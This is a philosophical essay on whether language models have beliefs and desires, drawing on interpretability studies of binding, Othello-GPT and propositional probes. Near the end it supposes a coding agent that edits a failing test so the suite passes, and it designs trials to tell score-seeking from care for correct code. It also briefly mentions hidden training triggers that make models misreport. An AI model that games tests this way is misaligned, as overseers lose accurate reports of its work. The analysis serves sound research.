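Knowing exactly what a model's state represents would not settle whether a desire report is true. Suppose researchers established that a coding agent has a state that represents the tests as passing on its next run. The agent might want them to pass, believe that they will, or be supposing that they will to plan what to do next. PC puts all three states in the same class.

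Chalmers stresses how much the attitude can matter, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. So each entry in his sketch of a thought log gives both an attitude and a content. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move. The queen's move is first a condition within a judgement and then the content of a goal.

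The minimal account distinguishes beliefs from desires by its second relation, being the same kind of attitude. For a coding agent with a state about the tests passing, the obvious evidence is what that state does. If the agent expects the tests to fail and keeps editing the program, the state is probably a desire. If the agent predicts that the tests will pass and acts the same way whatever the result, the state looks more like a belief.

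But deciding whether a model's state is the same kind of attitude as a person's is no easier than deciding whether the two have the same content. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that accounts of belief vary widely in how much detail they include. On one account, believing something includes finding contrary evidence unpleasant, which probably excludes language models. On another, a chess computer has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* similarly accepts that those who define attitudes by the detailed workings of human psychology may refuse to ascribe them to language agents.

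*Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that states can be more or less like beliefs in several ways, including how they respond to evidence and how freely they combine with other beliefs. It gives the example of people with Capgras delusion, who are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative but do not work out what else would have to be true. Some philosophers place this delusion halfway between belief and imagination. If attitudes shade into one another like this, whether two states are the same kind of attitude is also a matter of degree, so the minimal account's second abstraction faces a version of the problem Field raised for the first.

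### Relaxing both the attitude and its object

Chalmers avoids some of these difficulties by ascribing "generalized propositional attitudes," which need not be beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Their objects need not be propositions with the structure of sentences. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, even though it may not believe or want anything. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate without being much like a sentence. The map's content might be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure.

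The minimal account allows map-like states, because PC does not require a state to be sentence-like. But a map usually represents many things at once. If a model had a map-like representation of France, with the Eiffel Tower in Paris and hundreds of other landmarks, the state's content would be the whole arrangement. The state would therefore not be in the same class as Sara's belief, which concerns one tower and one city. This raises the question of whether it would be wrong to report that the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

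It need not be. Buchanan and Grzankowski hold that a "that" clause sometimes characterises only part of what a state represents. On this view, the report could be true because it correctly describes part of the map. There has to be a limit, or the model would believe everything that follows from the map, however long it took to work out. A natural limit would be what the model can readily use the map to answer or do, though this goes beyond PC.

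Applying PC to a thermostat requires a bigger change, because PC is about mental states and few people think a thermostat has any. If we widened PC to cover every state that represents, we could abstract contents from thermostats as well as from people. This may be all that engineers need to predict what a system will do. Chalmers recommends this approach partly because it avoids disputes about whether machines have minds.

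However, we learn much less about a model by ascribing a generalized attitude to it than by ascribing a genuine one. If the model wants the tests to pass only in the sense that a thermostat aims at 70 degrees, someone who denied that it wants anything has no reason to change their mind. Chalmers treats genuine belief and desire as a separate project, and thinks that there are several notions of belief, so disputes about which one is really belief will be partly verbal. For example, Shanahan writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, but explains that he means roughly that it is not always appropriate to use the word for them where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. Someone could accept that and still ascribe generalized beliefs to a chatbot.

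### What is left of the argument from structure

If the minimal account is correct, premise 2 of the argument from structure is false, because propositions neither represent nor have parts except in a derivative sense. Premise 3, which requires matching structure in the believer, then loses any support it drew from premise 2. Someone who accepts PC but still identifies propositions with tuples can keep premise 2, but gains little by it, since a state can represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris without having parts that match the tuple. Premise 3 could still be true for some other reason, such as a fact about what reasoning requires. Even if it is false, it does not follow that any language model believes that the tower is in Paris or wants the tests to pass. To have such a belief or desire, the model must be in a state that represents the tower or the tests in the right way, and that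 state must be a belief or a desire, respectively.

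## Whether believing requires sentence-like internal states

Fodor had a reason for premise 3 that does not depend on what propositions are. He argued that only a mind with sentence-like internal states could do what thinkers can do. He proposed that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of representations with reusable parts and rules for combining them. Someone who believes that Ann loves Bob would have an inner sentence with a symbol for Ann, a symbol for Bob and a symbol for loving, and this sentence would play the role of a belief. In a different role, the same sentence would be a desire that Ann love Bob. These sentences need not be in a spoken language, and thinkers need not notice them.

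### Ann loves Bob, Bob loves Ann

Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. Not every ability works this way. A tourist with a phrasebook might know the Hungarian for "Where is the station?" but not for "The station is here". Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this apparent feature of thought systematicity, and in 1988 they argued that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

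If thoughts are inner sentences, the two thoughts about Ann and Bob have the same three parts, so anyone who has the parts and the rule for combining them can form both. If each thought were a single state without parts, someone might be able to form one but not the other, and it would be a coincidence that this does not happen. According to Millière and Buckner, the usual explanation of productivity (the ability to understand endlessly many new sentences) also appeals to a limited stock of words and rules.

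Reasoning also supports the view that believing requires sentence-like internal states. A programmer who believes that the tests pass, and that if they pass the program is ready, concludes that it is ready. This step follows the rule of modus ponens, which applies in the same way whatever the premises are about. To apply it, a system must recognise one premise as part of the other. This is easy if the longer premise is an inner sentence that contains the shorter one, but it is hard to see how a system could do it if the longer premise has no parts. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition, which they define as one that follows a logical rule and operates on representations with language-like parts.

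Quilty-Dunn, Mandelbaum and Nicolas Porot restated Fodor's hypothesis in 2023. They describe a language of thought by six features that tend to occur together. It has separate parts, and a part stays the same when its role changes, so the same symbol stands for Ann whether she loves or is loved. It also has predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators such as "not" and "or", and abstract contents, and its representations can be used in many kinds of inference. They claim that much of cognition has this format, but not that all of it does. This makes their restatement easier to defend than Fodor's strongest claims, but it gives less support to premise 3 because it leaves room for beliefs in other formats.

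These arguments concern how human minds work, so a defender of premise 3 must add that nothing counts as a belief without systematicity and inference. This addition is plausible up to a point. If a system produced the words "Ann loves Bob" but could not understand "Bob loves Ann" or conclude that somebody loves Bob, we would suspect that it had learned a phrase without believing anything. The best case for premise 3 is therefore that a believer must be able to think related thoughts and draw simple conclusions, and that only sentence-like states make this possible.

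Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models in 2024. If belief required reasoning without any influence from the subject matter, many people would have no beliefs. When we require believers to make inferences, we can ask only that they draw simple conclusions fairly reliably, and a system might do that without inner sentences.

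Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to pose a dilemma for neural networks. Either a network is not systematic, which makes it a poor model of human thought, or it is systematic only because it implements a classical system of symbols and rules, much as transistors implement a computer program. Both possibilities are a problem for anyone who offers neural networks as an alternative to the language of thought, but only the first would count against a language model's having beliefs. If the model implemented a classical system, it would have the sentence-like states that premise 3 requires, and premise 4, that nobody has shown models to have such states, could turn out to be false.

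Experiments on whether neural networks are systematic have given mixed results. Researchers train a network on an artificial language, then test it on combinations left out of training. Standard transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, do almost perfectly when known words appear in familiar grammatical patterns. But Yao and Koller found in 2022 that transformers failed almost completely on unfamiliar patterns, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in the training data. Later researchers attributed these failures to quirks in the format of the test's answers, and transformers did much better once they removed the quirks. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, after which it matched people in accuracy and the kinds of errors it made. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations of what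 it had learned. That failure is more serious if the standard is an ideal symbol system than if it is people, who are not perfectly systematic either.

### Maps and the board in Othello-GPT

A tourist's map of Paris that puts the Eiffel Tower on the north bank of the Seine misrepresents where the tower is, although the map contains no subject, verb or predicate. Like the mouse's map that Chalmers discusses, an inner map that guided someone's walks through Paris could be accurate or inaccurate in much the same way as a belief.

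Maps are also systematic. A map that can show the tower west of the station can show the station west of the tower, because the two markers can swap places. Anyone who draws the tower west of the Louvre and the Louvre west of the Bastille has also drawn the tower west of the Bastille, without applying a rule of inference to two premises. So even if a believer must have internal states with parts it can rearrange, those states need not be sentences.

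A defender of the language of thought can reply that maps are bad at expressing disjunctions and conditionals. It is hard to draw a map showing that the tower is in either Paris or Lyon, or that the guidebook is wrong if the tower is in Rome. This is a good reason to think that a mind that used only maps could not believe everything people believe. But it only supports the claim that some beliefs require sentence-like states, which is weaker than premise 3. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is not obviously one of those beliefs.

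The best-known evidence that a language-model-like network can acquire something like a map comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without any picture or description of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that detect a feature in a network's activations, and these identified which squares held which discs. They also changed the activations so that a probe would classify a disc on one square as the other player's. Othello-GPT then predicted a next move that was legal on the altered board.

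Millière and Buckner explain that this second result is important because one can find some correspondence between the states of a large network and almost anything. A correspondence with the board therefore proves little unless the network's success depends on it. By that standard, the board readings in Othello-GPT are plausible examples of states that represent something without being sentences.

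Later research suggests that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board using what researchers have called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single consistent procedure. These heuristics are a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the model looks several moves ahead to find a winning line.

Othello-GPT may represent the board even if it relies on many local rules. If thirty such rules together lead it to treat a square as black, it can still be right or wrong about the square, and its next move may still depend on how it treats the square. But the local rules cast doubt on whether the readings of different squares fit together as they would on a map. They also make systematicity less certain, because a rule that works in one corner may have no counterpart in another. Othello is also a small, closed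 world with fixed rules, and Millière and Buckner describe it as controversial whether language models trained on ordinary text make similar use of correspondences with the real world.

### How language models keep track of who lives where

Researchers can test Premise 4 more directly in models trained on ordinary text. To distinguish "Ann loves Bob" from "Bob loves Ann", a system must track which person has which role, a problem psychologists call binding. Having the right concepts active is not enough to solve it. Chalmers notes that a system with the concepts of killing and of humans both active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not.

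Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta. The model read, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then had to say in which city one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches matching tags to each person and country that belong together, and answers by looking for the country whose tag matches the person's. In their account, the tags are vectors that the model adds to its representations of the countries:

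activation for France = f(France) + b(0)

activation for Thailand = f(Thailand) + b(1)

Here f(France) represents the country, b(0) matches Alice's tag and b(1) matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) from 500 samples, then added it to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second. If their account is right, this swaps the tags, and the model should answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

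The results below are the proportions of answers that agreed with the original text. For the last column, the researchers made the same kind of change with random vectors of equal length.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about first person | Questions about second person | First and second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | Not applicable |
| Countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
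| People's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, as expected if only the match between them matters. The model also seems to reuse tags across tasks. In a version with three people and three countries, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33, tags the researchers had estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task. Tags from a task with longer answers gave only 0.47.

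This is the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needs. The model's representation of France can combine with different tags, and the tags can combine with representations of other things. The researchers could change one part without destroying the other, which nobody could do with the propositions in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A. But models also use other methods. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that the model handled differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks and found that retrieving items by their position works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models rely more on two other mechanisms, one of which finds an item through the item paired with it.

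A tag also leaves something out. It pairs Alice with France but does not record how they are related, and the same pairing would serve if she had been born in France or hated it. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, therefore studied texts that relate each person to several things. One of their texts says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. We can lay out these facts as a grid:

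| | First relation: place of origin | Second relation: place of residence |
|---|---|---|
| First person: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues used a form of regression to predict a place's row and column from its activations in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and needed only a few dimensions to do so. The fit (R²) stayed at about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, across 13 kinds of text with different arrangements of people and relations. When they plotted the activations on the two most informative dimensions, the places formed a rough grid. They then moved the activation for a place such as "Berlin" around this plane, and the model's score for "Berlin" as the answer was highest in Berlin's own cell and fell as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations along the plane made the model's answers much less accurate, while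 disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

These states are structured, but they look more like entries in a table than like sentences. To say where Jose lives, the model seems to combine a row with a column. The column corresponds to the relation that the text introduced second, although relations with similar meanings also get similar positions. When Dai and colleagues fitted a regression to one subject, such as cities, it often worked poorly on another until they shifted the activations by an estimated amount. A symbol in Fodor's sense should transfer more easily between subjects. Most of the texts were also artificial, although they could identify the same structure in real documents that resembled their training examples. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that models may bind things in other ways too.

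### Who helps whom, and what follows

None of these experiments tests Fodor and Pylyshyn's own kind of example, because a person and a country cannot sensibly swap roles. Helping is a better test, since a teacher and a farmer can each help the other. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) included texts about people who help and follow one another, along with texts about quantities, spatial layouts, family trees and metro lines.

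Their probe represents each person or thing as a point in a space derived from the model's activations. People who stand in a relation should be close together, and the direction from one to the other should indicate which relation it is. If the direction from the teacher to the farmer means that the teacher helps the farmer, the opposite direction means that the farmer helps the teacher. Both thoughts then have the same parts and are distinguished by direction, without word order. The researchers also randomly switched between wordings such as "helps" and "is helped by" so that the probe could not succeed just by using word order.

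In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the probe's readings and the correct structure was about 0.8 for whether two things were related, and about 0.5 to 0.7 for how they were related. In a network of the same design with random weights, it was close to zero, so the structure came from the model's training and not just from a flexible probe. But the readings of who did what to whom became much less accurate when the texts mentioned more people. Adding only two people reduced the correlation by more than half. A classical system would apply the same rule to Ann and Bob however many other people were in the story. People also lose track in a crowded story, though, and some of the errors may come from the probe.

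The systematicity argument concerned which thoughts a system can have, but Fodor's case also depends on which conclusions it can draw. To study a similar ability, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. If a program contains the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. To find such a value, the network had to follow a chain of up to four steps through 16 lines of assignments, many of them irrelevant.

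The network learned in three phases. At first, it was right only about 12% of the time and had learned little more than that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned that the number on the first or second line is often the right answer. Finally, accuracy rose above 99.9%, regardless of which line contained the answer or how long the chain was.

To find out how the network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the starting number in a program and copied activations from the changed program into a run on the original. If the network then gave the new number as its answer, the information must have passed through the place where they inserted the activations. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from one line to the next. Certain attention heads, which are components that carry information between tokens, handled particular steps, and one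 head took part in both the second and third. In four-step programs, however, the researchers could not trace the number past the second step. The network also still used the early shortcut, often sending the answer directly to the end of the program when it was on the first line.

So a network can combine a general method with shortcuts, and the local rules in Othello-GPT do not show that such networks cannot learn general rules. Millière and Buckner regard this network as a clear case of computation that does not depend on the particular symbols. They leave open whether it makes bare inferential transitions, because its states may not have a language-like format. It is also uncertain whether models trained on ordinary text work this way. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, which the models' knowledge of the world can override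 when the two conflict.

### Decoding a fact and using it

A probe may find information in a network that has no influence on what the network does. Researchers had used probes to show that language models kept track of a changing situation in simple procedural texts. But when *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested what the models predicted, the results disagreed with the probe findings, which suggested that the models were either not capturing the situation or not using the information.

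This is why it matters that researchers intervene on activations as well as read them. Exchanging the tags in LLaMA-30b made nearly every correct answer wrong, and the random changes did not, which is strong evidence that the model used the tags for this task. The intervention with the polar probe is weaker evidence. Diego-Simón and colleagues pushed activations along the directions their probe had learned, and the probability of a correct answer changed. But they did not show that reversing the arrow from the teacher to the farmer makes the model answer that the farmer helps the teacher.

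The difference between presence and use is especially interesting when a model's output contradicts what a probe finds. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) read whole propositions from a model's activations. From the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." their method recovers WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They developed it on simple texts with a limited set of properties, but it also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The decoded propositions remained correct even when a malicious instruction in the text, a hidden trigger from training or a gender stereotype caused the model to give answers that did not follow the text.

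In these cases, something other than the decoded information determined the model's answer. To say that the model believed the text but failed to report its belief, we would need evidence that the information guided the model in some other way. The claim that it believed Greg to be a nurse would be much stronger if the information about Greg's job affected, say, which tool the model chose or what it wrote later in the story. If the information affected nothing, it would be a by-product, like a laptop's warmth.

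A decoded formula also doesn't show that the model combines its parts as symbols. The method of Feng and colleagues first reads names and jobs from separate tokens, then pairs those whose activations are similar in a part of the activation space that it uses for binding. The researchers' program writes WorksAs(Greg, nurse), with a predicate, brackets and two arguments in order, but the model need not contain anything with that form. Similarly, a program could turn a photograph into the sentence "The cat is on the mat" even though the photograph contains no sentence.

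Even the intervention on LLaMA-30b does not settle whether the parts are symbols. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two people tags that were close together in LLaMA-13b, a smaller model of the same family, the model confused the two people and its accuracy fell towards 50%. Variables in a computer program are either the same or different, with no degrees of closeness. A defender of the classical view can reply that a computer's voltages also vary continuously, and that a circuit fails when they are too close. But engineers design those circuits so that the program can ignore the voltages, and nobody has shown that a language model can ignore small differences between tags in the same way.

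Facts learned in training raise a further problem. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model must hold the link between Alice and France in its activations, because it has only just read about it, whereas it recalls the Eiffel Tower's location from its weights. Structure in the activations does not guarantee structure in the weights. GPT-J's one-way failure, after researchers edited it to place the tower in Rome, concerns facts recalled from the weights. That finding dates from 2022 and may not hold for the models of 2026. Even for GPT-J, it may reflect the edit more than the model. If a network stores the link from the tower to its city separately from the link from the city to its tower, changing one should leave the other as it was. The network would then be less systematic than a person who learns that the tower has moved, but it could still use the fact in the direction that the edit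 affected.

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) argues that language models make things up because they have no internal representation of propositions as true or false. He starts from the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", only blends of things that tend to occur together in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the binding experiments if it is meant to cover the text a model is reading. The tags in LLaMA-30b record who lives where, which a blend of Alice, Bob, France and Thailand would not do.

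Mácha's argument is more plausible for facts from training, where models often invent answers that sound right. But a system can represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris without representing that claim as true. Soames's cognitively primitive agents have beliefs even though they cannot think "That's not true" about any of them. A model that makes things up could also still have propositional beliefs, some of them false. Someone who misremembers a capital city has a false belief, but the error is no reason to think their beliefs lack structure.

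### From a structure that a model uses to one that belief requires

If a model can no longer answer correctly where Alice lives once its tags are removed, this shows that the model needs the tags for this task, but not that every believer needs them. Similarly, birds need feathers to fly, but this doesn't show that flight requires feathers, since bats fly without them. To establish premise 3, we would have to show that no other kind of state could support the related thoughts and simple inferences that belief requires, and experiments on systems that use only one kind cannot show this.

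Maps, and perhaps the grids that Dai and colleagues found, suggest that states that aren't sentence-like can support at least some beliefs. A model with the grid for Sean and Jose can answer questions about either person's origin or residence, and it could in principle swap their cities. Fodor's defenders can still insist that beliefs involving "if", "or" and "not" require sentence-like states, and we can learn little about these beliefs from the experiments on binding. If Fodor's defenders are right, a model without sentence-like states might be able to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but not that the program is ready if the tests pass.

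Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a coding agent may keep notes such as "If the tests pass, submit the change". One could argue that these are the sentence-like states that Fodor wanted, only outside the network, but the note can be part of what the agent believes only if the agent acts on it, for example by waiting when the tests fail. Written reasoning may not guide a model's answers in this way. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that some models do better after training on nonsensical reasoning.

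Whether premise 4 holds depends on what "matching structure" means. If it means parts that a model can recombine and uses in answering, researchers have found such structure in several models, for facts in short and mostly artificial texts. If it means the symbols and rules of a classical language of thought, nobody has shown that language models have them, but premise 3 would then require more than seems necessary for believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. These experiments all concern what a model takes to be true, so they don't show what kind of state, if any, would be a desire for the tests to pass.

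## Ascribing beliefs and desires from behaviour alone

A programmer who says that a coding agent wants the tests to pass has usually seen only the agent's behaviour. Several theories of belief and desire imply that behaviour can be enough to justify such a claim. If one of them is right, we can say what a language model believes or wants without first finding inner sentences, maps or binding tags in it.

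### Defining belief and desire together

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker treats propositions as sets of possible worlds and defines belief and desire by how they lead to action. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. If we know that Carla wants a beer, her walk to the fridge is evidence that she believes there is beer in it, and if we know that she believes this, the walk is evidence that she wants one.

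The definition is useful even though each half mentions the other attitude, because it constrains pairs of attitudes in the way that x + y = 10 constrains pairs of numbers. Many pairs of attitudes fit a single action, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy that equation. For example, Carla might have gone to the fridge because she wanted milk and believed there was milk in it. Watching her do other things can rule out some of the pairs that fit this action, as adding more equations would rule out pairs of numbers.

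Stalnaker thought that actions alone would still fit too many combinations of beliefs and desires, so he added that a belief must, under normal conditions, carry information about what is believed. Carla's state should cause her to go to the fridge and should also normally depend on what is in it. This condition concerns how the state is connected to the world and doesn't require the state to be sentence-like.

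### Interpreting a whole system

Interpretationism ties attitudes to good explanations of behaviour, and Daniel Dennett's version uses a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. We assume that the system is rational, then work out what it ought to believe given what it could have found out, and what it ought to want given its needs or purposes. We predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. A chess player does this when they expect a computer opponent to take an undefended queen, even if they know nothing about its program. If such predictions are reliable in many situations, Dennett counts the system as having those beliefs and desires.

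Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who can tell which sentences a stranger accepts, and when, but doesn't know what the sentences mean or what the stranger believes. If the stranger accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can take it to mean that it is raining, but only by assuming that the stranger is usually right about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should make such assumptions throughout, treating the stranger as mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Davidson held that a creature nobody could interpret in this way would have no beliefs. He also held that belief requires language, which rules out the chess computer but not chatbots.

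In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including both his behaviour and what happens inside his skull, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. For Lewis, the beliefs and desires we ascribe should give Karl good reasons for what he does, and they should be ones that a person with his history and evidence could reasonably have. For a coding agent, the physical facts would include its weights, its activations and how its developers trained it. A follower of Lewis can agree that behaviour is usually all the evidence we need, but still hold that activations might decide between two interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well.

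### New names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They contrast it with a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are like libraries or printing presses and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words can have meaning only in the way a photocopy's words do. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects them to what a biographer wrote.

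Language models' ability to write new sentences does not by itself refute bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces names in existing sentences and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but its words and grammatical form come from text written by people. Lederman and Mahowald argue that most text from language models could get its meaning in a similar way.

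New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model had no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald also expect models to be able to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name parts of it that did not exist until then.

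When a person introduces a name, the usual explanation is that they intend it to stand for someone. A bibliotechnist must find a suitable intention in some human being instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But models without this training would probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
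- The model's creators. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user. But a program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the same request.
- The reader. But a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has written in sand, and those words don't mean anything.

The reply about random prompts relies on a judgement about a very odd situation. A bibliotechnist need not share that judgement, and can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald allow for this, and claim only that new names are some evidence for attitudes. If we suppose that GPT-4 intended the name for Robespierre, we can easily predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. According to interpretationism, having an intention consists in this kind of explanatory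 success, so anyone who gives interpretationism a reasonable chance of being true should become somewhat more confident that language models have attitudes. This seems right, although the intention need only last for one conversation.

### From answers to beliefs and goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from ordinary users' claim that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that whatever acts has intentions, and that whatever has intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that can believe and desire things, regardless of how it works inside.

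Cappelen and Dever treat the answers as evidence of belief. They do not claim that believing consists in giving those answers, so their view is not interpretationism. They compare the case to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, which is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be found the same way.

Cappelen and Dever argue that if a model answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain but didn't know it, the correct answer would look like a fluke, and we would have no reason to ask the model about other capitals. Teachers set exams because they take correct answers to show knowledge. By this reasoning, anyone who accepts that the model answered but denies that it knew must explain why models should be an exception.

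A sceptic can also challenge the first step, that the model understands the question. Cappelen and Dever defend this step by arguing that people hardly ever mistake mindless things for minded ones, or the reverse. They estimate that we get this right well over 99% of the time. They think even ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, did not fool people for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who doesn't know he is talking to ELIZA replies "this is ridiculous" by its fourth sentence.

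But people and refrigerators are easy to tell apart. A cashier who has never mistaken toy money for real money might still accept a good forgery. Language models are a harder case than refrigerators because developers train them on the kind of text that people use to recognise one another's minds. *Talking about Large Language Models* warns that conversation with a language model can create the illusion of a thinking creature. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which agrees with part of Cappelen and Dever's programme, accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions. Cappelen and Dever admit in a note that if we detect minds by recognising people, we should not expect to be reliable about non-human minds. They doubt that we do, since we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures quite unlike us. The widespread habit of ascribing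 beliefs to chatbots is therefore some evidence that chatbots have beliefs, but weaker evidence than a success rate of 99% suggests.

The argument also establishes less about desires than about beliefs. If a model answers "Madrid", the answer itself indicates what the model believes, but if a coding agent edits a file, we can infer at most that it has some goal, not which one.

### Superficialism

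Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that what someone believes depends only on facts near the surface, such as what they would do, say and consciously experience. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to recoil at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair, and so on. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, so someone with this belief might still wear plaid dungarees to put off a suitor.

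Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. On his view, being an extravert is just being disposed to act and react in outgoing ways. Something in an extravert's brain gives her those dispositions, but a creature with the same dispositions and a different brain would be just as extraverted. He also argues that we care what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because we want to know what she would like for her birthday and what she is quietly thinking about a boyfriend who wears them, and that her neural architecture interests us only because it supports such preferences and thoughts.

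Since he includes conscious experience, Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without any could at best be an in-between case of a believer. For machines he therefore defines a further notion, "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it does roughly the following:

- It consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
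- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It commonly draws obvious conclusions from it when they matter.
- It keeps doing these things unless it meets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel intends the approach in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) to cover every attitude, including desire. We could write a similar list for an agent that wants* the tests to pass. It would keep working while they fail, try a second method if the first did not help, and stop once they passed. A programmer can easily observe all this, but other desires would lead an agent to do the same things.

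### A coding agent edits a failing test

Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that gives the number of days in February for any year. For 1900 the program returns 28, which is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. One test expects 29, so it fails. The agent changes the 29 in the test to 28, and all the tests pass.

At least two pairs of attitudes explain the edit equally well:

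- The agent believes that the test is wrong, and it wants the code to be correct.
- The agent believes that only the score counts, meaning the number of tests that pass, and it wants a high score.

Both pairs fit Stalnaker's definition, because in each case the edit would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. The agent might report "I corrected an error in the test", but an agent that wanted only the score might write this too. To tell the pairs apart, we have to put the agent in situations where each pair would lead to a different action.

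| Trial | If the agent wants correct code | If the agent wants a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The test is right, and the program has a bug that is hard to find | It works on the program or says that it is stuck | It edits the test |
| The test is wrong, but the agent knows that the score depends on a locked copy of it | It leaves the program alone and reports the faulty test | It makes the program return 29 for 1900 |
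| The program and the test both say 29 for 1900, so every test passes | It corrects both | It leaves both alone |
| The agent knows that nobody will score the work | It works as before | It has no reason to continue |

We would have to repeat each trial with different programs and instructions, since any single edit could be a slip. The locked copy is especially informative. If the agent knowingly gives up points to keep the program right, it is hard to argue that it wants only the score. If it makes the program return 29, it seems not to want correct code, unless it wrongly believes 1900 was a leap year. We can check by asking it in an unrelated conversation how many days February had in 1900.

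These predictions depend on the agent's other beliefs, so no trial tests a pair of attitudes on its own. An agent that wants a high score but suspects that a hidden reviewer deducts points for tampering and for bad code might behave in all four trials as if it wanted correct code. We could tell it that there is no reviewer, but then we would need to know whether it believed us.

A difference in how confident an agent is can also look like a difference in how much it cares. Let p be the agent's confidence that the test is wrong. Suppose that editing the test is worth v to the agent if the test is wrong and nothing otherwise, and that editing the program is worth w if the test is right and nothing otherwise. The agent then does better on average by editing the test if

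p × v > (1 − p) × w.

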